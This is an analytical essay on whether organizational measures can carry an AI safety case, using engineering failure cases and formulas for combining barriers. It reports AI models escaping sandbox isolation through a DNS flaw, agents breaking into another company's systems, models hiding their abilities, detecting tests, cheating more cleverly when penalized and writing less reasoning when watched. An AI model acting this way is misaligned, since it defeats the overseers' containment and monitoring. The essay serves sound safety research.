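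Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works. Advocates of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work incorrectly.

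In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies and requested 69 programs across three programming languages, of which 48 passed the entry tests. At least two of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many had made the same geometry mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

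Using different AI tools did not prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. In 87 of the 158 pairs where the programs came from different agent systems and each failed at least once, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million test inputs, and a majority vote among three failed on 131, about a third as many. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut failures more than a thousandfold, to an average of less than one in the million tests.

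This is a warning for developers who use one AI model to monitor another, because a monitor from a different company may still have the same blind spots. However, the experiment concerned ordinary programming mistakes, so it doesn't estimate how often two monitors would miss the same act of sabotage.

### Shared parts and shared staff

Barriers can look different and still depend on the same thing. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The NRC handbook describes a 1998 failure at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, where some backup water pumps ran on electric motors and others on steam turbines. Pumps of both types failed because of their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft, so the different power sources gave no protection.

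The handbook lists four things that can link failures: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. All four have counterparts in an AI company, where the sandbox, the filter and the shutdown control may run on the same cloud service, rely on the same login system, reuse the same code and depend on the same few engineers. An attacker with an administrator's password, or a manager who cuts the time for safety work before a release, might disable all three.

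Some barriers depend directly on each other. If operators shut a model down only when the filter raises an alarm, the shutdown adds no protection when the filter misses something. Counting them as separate barriers in the formula would make the developer's case look about 50 times stronger than it is.

Developers can reduce these links by running the shutdown control on separate hardware, giving it to a separate team, and letting operators use it without waiting for an alarm. These changes lower β, but in the worked example it would have to fall a thousandfold, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000.

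### A system that looks for weaknesses

Unlike a pump or a geometry program, a misaligned model may look for the conditions in which its barriers are weakest. This concern is no longer purely theoretical, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026.

Suppose a model can try repeatedly to get through three independent barriers, each of which fails in 1 attempt in 50. If the model had to get through all three in a single attempt, it would need 125,000 attempts on average. But if it can work on one barrier at a time and keep its progress, as when a stolen password still works the next day, it needs about 50 attempts for each, or 150 in all. Even fully independent barriers can therefore give far less protection than multiplying their failure rates suggests. The developer's best hope is to notice an early attempt and stop the model before it makes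 the rest.

The model's capability is also a common cause of failure. Developers may not know how capable a new model is, and whatever they underestimate will affect every barrier. Say there is a 99 percent chance that they have judged the model correctly, in which case each barrier has a 1.5 percent chance of failing. There is a 1 percent chance that the model is much more capable than they think, and each barrier then has a 50 percent chance of failing. On average, a barrier still fails about 1 time in 50. But the chance that all three fail is

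0.99 × 0.015³ + 0.01 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.00125

That is 1 in 800, or 125 times the threshold. The result would be the same even if the developer had built the three barriers with separate hardware, code and staff, because it comes from being wrong about one fact that affects all three.

Greater capability weakens some barriers more than others. A computer with no network connection keeps a highly capable model offline just as well as a weaker one. But the more capable model may be better at persuading an employee to connect the computer, so even a physical barrier can depend on people whom a model could influence.

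### Five tests for a compensating measure

A compensating measure is one that a developer offers, and others accept, in place of a safety property or safeguard that is missing or unproven. The ways barriers fail suggest five tests for such a measure. A measure that fails one of these tests may still be worth having because it can reduce risk, but it cannot fully replace evidence that the model is aligned.

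1. It works in the worst case. The formula asks how often barriers fail when the model is misaligned, so a good record with a cooperative model is weak evidence. Testers have to attack the barrier themselves or instruct a capable model to do so, and a model that hides its abilities could still make the barrier look better than it is. Process evidence fails this test immediately, because in the worst case the model is misaligned despite the careful process.

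2. It is independent, both of the other measures and of the model. In a draft guide, NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), the agency's staff consider the watchdog timer, a device that detects when a processor has frozen. They advise making it independent of the processor it monitors. Using a second copy of a model to monitor the first does the opposite, since any misalignment that arose in training would be present in both.

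3. The developer can verify it. Replacing one unverifiable property with another gains nothing. Engineers can inspect the rules that block a sandbox's network traffic and try to get around them. An AI monitor is harder to accept, because it is itself a neural network whose behavior in unfamiliar situations nobody can guarantee.

4. It acts in time. The time needed to detect a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision must be shorter than the time the model needs to cause serious harm. A weekly review of a model's activity may uncover a slow theft of data, but it cannot stop an attack that takes an hour.

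5. It stays adequate as capability grows. If a more capable model raises each barrier's chance of failure from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5, the chance that three independent barriers all fail rises a thousandfold, from 8 in a million to 8 in 1,000. A developer therefore has to state the level of capability for which it tested a measure, and test again before a model exceeds it. During training, a model may pass that level between one test and the next.

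## The argument that the organization can carry the safety case

A developer whose measures passed all five tests would not need to show that its model is aligned. The argument for organizational assurance is that developers can reach that position with means they already have. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody will be able to verify that a frontier model is aligned in time for the decisions developers face now.
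2. Safety belongs to a system in its context, not to a model alone.
3. Inspectors can examine a developer's organizational measures today.
4. Adequate measures keep the harm within acceptable limits, whatever the model is like.
5. The safety case should therefore rest on those measures.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines points from different people. OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, and it has opened some of its measures to inspection. Computer scientists and safety engineers have argued that safety depends on context. None of them claims that a developer's measures would limit the harm from every possible model, or that a safety case should rest on those measures alone.

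### Layers whose weight shifts

OpenAI's practice comes closest to the argument. In its November 2026 account, the company names four layers of protection: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block unwanted actions, and monitoring. How much it relies on each depends on the model's life-cycle stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the environments in which OpenAI trains its frontier models have no live connection to the internet. The models run in sandboxes with restricted permissions, inside virtual machines and behind further network boundaries. Once employees start using a model, it can reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring. When OpenAI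 releases a model to the public, it has to guard against misuse and misalignment on a much larger scale.

Containment provides most of the protection while the model can reach very little, and alignment matters more as the model gains freedom. This shift runs against the general argument that the organization can carry the safety case. OpenAI also wants stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, IT之家 reports. In its September guidelines, the company called alignment training the first line of defense, according to The Indian Express. So OpenAI's policy supports relying on the organization for a time and in a closed setting, then relying on evidence about the model.

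### Alignment cannot be verified soon

The first premise is currently well supported. OpenAI explained in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that nobody can put a model in every environment it might encounter, so the company relies on proxies. It uses fixed tests for known problems, observes models in training and in use, and has AI agents try to provoke misbehavior.

The proxies can mislead in unexpected ways. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect a model that recognizes a test to behave better in it. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, but such comparisons don't show whether any of the models is aligned enough.

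The word "soon" makes the premise a forecast, which progress in interpretability could prove wrong. If nobody can verify alignment, a developer has a reason to want other grounds for confidence, but this doesn't show that other grounds exist. Under the affirmative safety rule that Wasil and colleagues describe, being unable to verify alignment is a reason to stop.

### Safety in a context

The slogan behind the second premise comes from *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that lure people to a harmful web page or attachment. The email may only say that a deadline is near and ask the reader to click on a link. The model that writes it has no access to the page behind the link, so it cannot distinguish the request from ordinary marketing. A model that could never write a phishing email would have to refuse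 to write emails at all. Similarly, a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all help with bioengineering.

Safety engineers reach a similar view from experience with machines. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish "upstream" safety, which concerns a general-purpose model and its capabilities, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a product in use. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers have to limit the force it can apply. The same robot in a factory mainly endangers the maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

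How alarming a test result is also depends on what the model is used for, as McDermid and colleagues point out. They note that safety engineers may require an unsafe failure rate of one in a million operations or less. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards have succeeded in tens of percent of tests, which looks far too high by that standard but may be less serious in some uses than in others.

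A context helps only if someone can define it. McDermid and colleagues describe a flat electric motor for cars, which one manufacturer might fit to every wheel and another might fit only to the rear axle, as a single motor. Analyzing the motor for all possible uses is harder than analyzing it in one car, and a general-purpose AI model has far more uses than a motor. The second premise therefore helps a developer most when the model stays in a closed laboratory with a known list of tools, and least when millions of people can use it as they like.

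A fair reply is that safety is sometimes a model property, in the sense that changing the model can be the best way to prevent harm. In other cases it is better to change the system around the model or the setting in which people use it, and the choice has to be assessed case by case. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this. They say that developers should align models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, and they deny that alignment and red teaming are useless. This leaves the weaker premise that evidence about the model is not enough by itself, which is plausible but does not show that a safety case can do without such evidence.

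### From misuse to a model that acts on its own

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and they thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward in unintended ways. The difference matters a great deal here because the people in charge of a misaligned model may lack the crucial information, whereas in a case of misuse a person knows the harmful purpose and the model has no information about it.

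Suppose two models run in identical sandboxes with identical tools, and each finds a hole in the network's defenses. One reports the hole and the other uses it to get out. The context is the same, so the difference in safety comes from the models. By escaping, the second model also leaves the context that the safety case described.

One part of the argument does carry over, because the harm a model can do depends on what it can reach, whether a criminal is directing it or it is acting on its own. A misaligned model with no network connection is less dangerous than the same model with an administrator's password.

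Most of the defenses that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are also outside the developer's organization. Against phishing, they favor email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which protect people whether a person or a model wrote the email. The main exception is monitoring. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can review an account's past queries for malicious use. They argue that this is easier than building safety into the model because an analyst can look at hundreds of queries together. If the developer discovers phishing late, it may still be able to close the account, but discovery may come too late if a model has already copied itself elsewhere.

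### What an inspection can establish

The third premise became more plausible in November 2026, when OpenAI reached agreements with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro, 2026) reports that they will receive access to saved versions of models, source code, monitoring systems, internal documentation and staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

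Mowshowitz points out that Apollo's access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo's team of six will have four months. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Even a complete inspection may establish only that a measure exists and that staff use it as described, not that it would stop a capable model. On September 20, 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. It got past the network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. An inspector with access to the settings could in principle have found the flaw,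 but would have had to know where to look.

Attacking a measure therefore provides better evidence than reading about it. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend testing sandboxes with checkpoints, saved versions of a model from partway through training. They also recommend attacking every service the model could access, as The Indian Express reports. A checkpoint used as the attacker is similar to the model that the sandbox must contain, but the finished model may be more capable.

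Safety culture is harder to inspect than a sandbox. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court may take years to decide whether the allegations are true, but a regulator ruling on a training run would need to judge the same culture within weeks.

A developer also has reasons not to test its own model too hard. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a company that builds the most powerful possible attack using its own model may have to admit that it is releasing something dangerous that it cannot fix. They recommend that outsiders lead such tests. McDermid and colleagues see merit in going further by having the developer give regulators a safety case and a red team respond with a "risk case" arguing that the system is unsafe. Habli, a co-author of that proposal, was less favorable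 in a later paper with Feakins and Morgan, which notes that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected them.

### Limiting the harm from any model

The fourth premise carries most of the argument, and the other three do not imply it. Let H(M, C) be the probability of a catastrophe when model M runs in context C. To say that safety depends on context is to say that H changes with C as well as with M. The fourth premise requires something much stronger:

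H(M, C) ≤ t for every model M that the developer might have produced

Here t is the acceptable risk, such as 1 in 100,000. In the formula for combining barriers, this means setting the probability of misalignment to 1. A developer might show that its sandbox makes a particular model a hundred times safer and still be far from showing that the sandbox would contain the worst model its training could have produced.

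The engineers who insist on assessing safety in context do not claim that the organization can carry the safety case. McDermid and colleagues borrow the term "particular risk" from aviation, where it covers failures with unusually wide effects. For example, fragments from a burst engine that escape its casing can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. They think a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself is best treated as a risk of this kind. That ability might be harmless, or it might be a common cause of many other harms.

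McDermid and colleagues therefore include the model in the safety case. They outline separate modules, including one for the system in use, one for AI trained for a specific purpose, and one for the general-purpose model. Evaluations and red teaming support this last module. They want redundant and diverse safeguards, but also some components that are highly reliable in themselves.

OpenAI does not hold the fourth premise for its most capable models either. According to IT之家, it concluded from the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face that it cannot rely on sandboxing alone to contain them. In August, OpenAI also said it expected models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. This might let security keep pace with capability, but the company's security would then depend on whether the defending models were aligned.

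### Safety cases as engineers would rebuild them

Feakins and colleagues would rebuild frontier safety cases around hazard management. The developer first defines the system and its context, then identifies the events that could cause harm. It eliminates the hazards it can and makes harm from the others less likely or less severe. It records the remaining risk, which a named risk owner must either accept or spend more on reducing. The developer repeats this work from the first design decisions until it retires the system.

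They illustrate the process with a model's ability to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some of that ability comes from the training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant text. The developer can train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer can then add deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on human feedback may also make the model more likely to flatter its users, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that.

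The sample safety case starts from the claim that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. It then covers two hazardous events, one of which is deceptive alignment. For each, the developer has to present controls that apply during development, at deployment and afterwards. Even a well-managed developer therefore has to address misalignment directly as a hazard.

Organizational evidence is still important in this approach. A hazard log, for example, shows which dangers the developer has identified and who is responsible for each one. Organizational decisions can also change the model itself and prevent a hazard before training begins. Managers might reject a new architecture that performs better but prevents the people monitoring the model from seeing its reasoning.

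Feakins and colleagues suggest that more capable and opaque systems may have a greater need for safe organizations, but this does not imply that a safe organization is enough. They also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believed. They take the term from the official review of the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan. A case built mostly on policies, minutes and organization charts seems especially prone to this problem, since a developer can produce all of them without making any model safer.

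Feakins and colleagues recommend applying to AI a rule that British regulators use to decide when a developer has reduced a risk enough. The risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the developer keeps reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues see this as a way to handle catastrophes so severe that any chance of them would otherwise seem to outweigh everything else.

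Applying the rule requires numbers that an AI developer may not have. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a measure that lowers its probability by 1 in a million is worth $100 million. A developer would then have to buy a $50 million sandbox improvement that lowered the probability by that much. But to estimate the reduction, it must know roughly how likely its model is to be misaligned and how well the sandbox would contain it. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI.

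### A limited capability, deployment and time

The argument is strongest when it is restricted to the claim that organizational assurance is enough for a model of limited capability, in a limited deployment, for a limited time.

The limit on capability changes "every model" in the fourth premise to "every model below a stated level of capability". If a sandbox has withstood weeks of attack by expert hackers, and the model inside cannot complete break-ins that take an expert an hour, the developer can argue that the sandbox will hold whether or not the model is aligned. This argument combines two of the four kinds that McDermid and colleagues list from earlier work on AI safety cases. The first is inability, which means that the model could not cause a catastrophe, and the second is control, which means that existing measures would prevent one. The developer doesn't need the argument from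 trustworthiness, which is that the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended.

Even this version depends on a model property, because someone has to verify that the model's capability is below the stated level. That should be easier than verifying alignment, because testers can train a model to bring out a dangerous ability and add a margin for whatever they miss. But McDermid and colleagues question how strong an argument from inability can be when nobody fully understands the model. The margin is also thinnest for frontier models, which are most likely to exceed what anyone has tested the barriers against.

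A limited deployment makes mistakes easier to correct. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model trained for long tasks, which some of its employees had been using, had failed in important ways that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests, began to monitor whole sequences of actions instead of single steps, and then restored limited access. It could do this because the model was still inside the company. The stopping system that OpenAI describes in *Control Room* (2026), which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, also operates inside the company, on its research infrastructure.

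A time limit on a permit keeps small risks from adding up only if renewals count the earlier risk. If a misaligned model has a 1 in a million chance each week of getting past every barrier, the total risk after ten weeks is about 1 in 100,000, which is the threshold that Wasil and colleagues proposed. After two years it is about 1 in 10,000. A regulator who treats each ten-week renewal as a fresh start will therefore exceed the threshold.

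The limit also gives the developer time to learn about the model. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the company for withdrawing its model in July and accepted monitoring as one layer of defense. He rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution for models that keep trying to get around their restrictions and keep getting better at it. He thought gradual deployment could work if developers used it to find the underlying problem, but not if they only patched each new failure. On that view, a developer seeking a second ten weeks should have to show what it learned about the model in the first ten.

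## The argument that institutions cannot offset an unknown catastrophic property

Restricting organizational assurance to models of limited capability leaves out the models that people worry about most. Critics hold that for those models no organization is good enough. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The harm from a misaligned model may be irreversible.
2. Nobody knows in advance how large the harm would be or what form it would take, so nobody can build a barrier to match it.
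3. Institutions become reliable by learning from their failures, and an irreversible harm leaves no chance to learn.
4. Growing capability weakens the barriers.
5. A safety case that rests on the organization is therefore unsound, however good the organization is.

This is a reconstruction too, since each critic argues for only some of these steps. "Unsound" means the case fails to establish its claim. The developer's barriers might still hold, and the argument doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

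The argument is against what Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), calls the operational excellence theory, the view that a developer can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level by running its operations very well and being moderately cautious. He attributes this view to Amodei, who wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build powerful AI safely, or why he thinks it would realize in time if it could not.

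### Irreversible harm and the costs of halting

Survivors of most industrial disasters can investigate and rebuild, but they might not be able to after an AI system had taken control from people. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That is one expert's judgment, but the premise requires only that such an outcome is possible.

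Halting also has costs, and some of them are irreversible. Fist and Khan point out in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (2026) that advances in AI could produce new cures for diseases. If halting delays those cures, people may die waiting for them. Amodei thinks a pause is undesirable partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander thinks that campaigns for safety-minded companies to stop even if their rivals carry on make a good outcome less likely if the race continues. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

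These drawbacks matter for deciding whether to go ahead, but they do not repair a safety case. A surgeon may be right to attempt an operation that kills half of the patients if all of them would otherwise die, but that doesn't make the operation safe. Similarly, a developer that goes ahead because a rival would be worse is choosing what it sees as the lesser evil, and it should defend the choice on those grounds.

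### The chance that the safety case is wrong

The possibility of irreversible harm is a reason to set thresholds as low as 1 in 100,000. But it is hard to support a claim that a risk is so small, because the argument for it may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

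P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety case supplies only P(X | A), the risk if its own reasoning is correct. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the case is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is. The flawed cases then contribute

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

The possibility of a flaw in the safety case adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which alone reaches the threshold that Wasil and colleagues proposed. The developer with three independent barriers calculated a risk of 8 in a million, which was below the threshold. Allowing for a flaw raises the total to about 18 in a million, nearly twice the threshold, and better barriers would reduce only the 8 in a million that the developer calculated.

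A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher.

One of their examples is the safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that its collisions might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A key analysis in the report used about 30 steps to calculate that the risk was less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

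The analysis was flawed because it treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, although people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, less than 1 in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety case doesn't necessarily mean that the machine is dangerous.

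Ord and colleagues look for errors in an argument's background theory, in its model of the situation, and in its calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. An AI developer is in a worse position because it has no well-tested theory of what training produces. If its safety argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and a flaw leaves a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe, the risk is 1 in 1,000, or 100 times the threshold of 1 in 100,000.

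A developer can reduce this risk by giving a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Physicists used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared might create black holes. They argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, the black holes should be unable to lose their electric charge, so they would have detectable effects elsewhere in the universe. If that was wrong too, the long lives of dense stars showed that such black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

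For an AI developer, the natural pair would be an argument that its barriers hold and an argument that its model is aligned, because they use different evidence. Two arguments about the same company are more likely to share a mistake. But the formula applies equally to a developer that claims to have verified alignment, since the verification could be wrong. The formula is therefore a reason not to rely on any single argument, whether it is about institutions or about the model.

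Ord and colleagues address the objection that this reasoning would prohibit almost everything, since no argument is certain. They reply that dropping a pencil, for example, could not plausibly destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the Challenger disaster, adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

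### Barriers against an unknown hazard

Engineers can choose the height of a sea wall from records of past floods, but an AI developer has no comparable record for a model more capable than any before it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the company's models had developed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. It had not been clear beforehand that they would appear when they did. He expects more such abilities to follow. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

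Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that a safety engineer begins by drawing a system boundary between what the designer is responsible for and the environment. If the boundary is too small, the safety case will miss some of the designer's own risks, and if it is too large, the designer will have to answer for risks that nobody in the company can control. The engineer also specifies an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which the system should be safe.

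OpenAI's July incident shows how difficult it is to decide where the system boundary lies. A boundary around the company's own computers would leave out Hugging Face, where the agents did the damage, while one around everything the agents could reach would include much of the internet. Long also notes that safety engineers usually consider intended use and set aside adversarial use. Adversarial use is hard to set aside if the model is misaligned, because the adversary may then be inside the system boundary.

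The operational design domain has a similar weakness. Ryan and McDermid (2024) observe in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that it relies on human understanding of how conditions vary and where a system's limits lie. People can't easily specify every situation that a general-purpose agent might find or create, the way they can specify the weather in which a self-driving car may operate.

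Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, concludes that it isn't clear whether these methods work for advanced AI or how to apply them. He thinks the obstacles are the same scientific problems as in agent foundations, the theory of how intelligent agents work.

Part of the hazard is more predictable than this suggests. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied three established safety methods to an AI coding agent working inside a frontier company and identified hazardous scenarios that current risk frameworks do not address, though a lack of public information limited the analysis. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and recommends examining the actual paths to disaster. That is good advice for foreseeable dangers such as stolen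 passwords, but a list of known hazards can't show that it is complete.

For weak models, a better reply is that their limited abilities cap the harm they could do. In 2024, Anthropic called this probably the cleanest argument for the models of the time, but said there was no obvious way yet to make a safety case against certain threats from AI systems with sophisticated strategic abilities.

Two years later, writing for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argued in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that still nobody knew, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Safety cases would therefore rest on unprincipled judgments made under heavy pressure to keep going. He expected companies to continue dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

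Whether that happens depends partly on the auditors' incentives, but the claim that no method exists is itself a serious problem for organizational assurance. If nobody knows what would count as a compelling case, even an excellent organization has no standard to meet. Westover is describing the present state of knowledge, though, and wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment. His argument therefore supports the conclusion that no organization can make the case now, but leaves open whether one could later.

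He also wants AI companies to become secure against attacks by foreign states. Even if a company never releases a dangerous model, he thinks criminals or a hostile government could steal its methods and use them. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano's related worry that a very powerful AI might leak or be stolen while a company delays using it for safety reasons. Both critics therefore value strong organizations, which may even be necessary for a safe pause, but neither thinks a strong organization justifies continuing.

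### Past survival and near misses

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found erosion in these seals after earlier flights, in one case a third of the way through the seal's radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three.

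Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. If a bridge is designed to carry a load without damage and that load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others. Feynman compared relying on the earlier successful flights to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot.

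Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000, the same figure as the proposed threshold for AI. By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Earlier rockets had failed far more often, 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring a rocket's failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

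NASA had formal reviews and safety criteria, but it gradually weakened them. Challenger's main engines worked perfectly on its last flight, yet Feynman found the same decline in their certification. Originally, two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. Cracks then appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest at 1,375 seconds, measured as running time at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit for the blades, which left no margin. Officials also stopped counting a cracked blade as a failure unless it broke completely. An inspector who checked only whether staff were following the current rules might have found nothing wrong.

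But Feynman's report also gives a reason to doubt the premise that institutions cannot learn in time. He wrote that unless the real chance of failure is extremely small, a reasonable number of flights will produce troubles and near failures, which statisticians can use to estimate that chance. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend checking whether a risk estimate correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents.

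Counting near misses can greatly reduce the number of training runs a developer needs to support a claim about the catastrophe rate. Suppose that 100 near misses occur for every catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, 300 runs without a near miss would support a near-miss rate below 1 in 100, and so a catastrophe rate below 1 in 10,000. If the developer counted only catastrophes, it would need 30,000 runs without one to support the same claim. But the calculation works only if the developer knows the ratio of near misses to catastrophes and that ratio stays the same as models change.

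AI companies have already had incidents to learn from. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented the attack, and that control can keep pace with capability if companies invest enough in it. The attack is informative on both accounts, so the premise is too strong as stated.

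Learning from near misses requires people to see them and treat them as warnings. NASA's managers saw the eroded seals but took them as evidence of safety. With AI, near misses may become harder to see. Christiano reports that when developers penalize models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A company's count of incidents could then fall while the danger stays the same or grows. Christiano also doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong and respond appropriately.

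### Ceilings on capability

Greater capability already seems to be weakening two methods that developers use to check their models. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse still.

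AI systems could also help strengthen the barriers, provided that they do not sabotage the work. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* also raises this condition. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match the potential acceleration in training.

Crooked Timber's *If a chatbot prompt like 'find Australian medicine statistics'* (2026) goes further, arguing that a program whose workings nobody understands will treat external constraints as obstacles, because the point of giving it a task is to have it get around obstacles. The article concludes that developers will usually have to give up some of the abilities that make agents useful, such as logging in with passwords or making payments. The claim about constraints is too sweeping, because a program that treats a missing network connection as an obstacle may still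 be unable to get around it. But giving up abilities follows the same logic as a capability ceiling. If a safeguard holds only up to some level of capability, the developer can stay below that level.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed ceilings of this kind on November 30, 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor a model, because monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable.

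Altman and Brockman would keep a ceiling even for perfectly aligned AI, because AI vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. In their view, verified alignment would not be enough by itself either.

To measure capability, they favor perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

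log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

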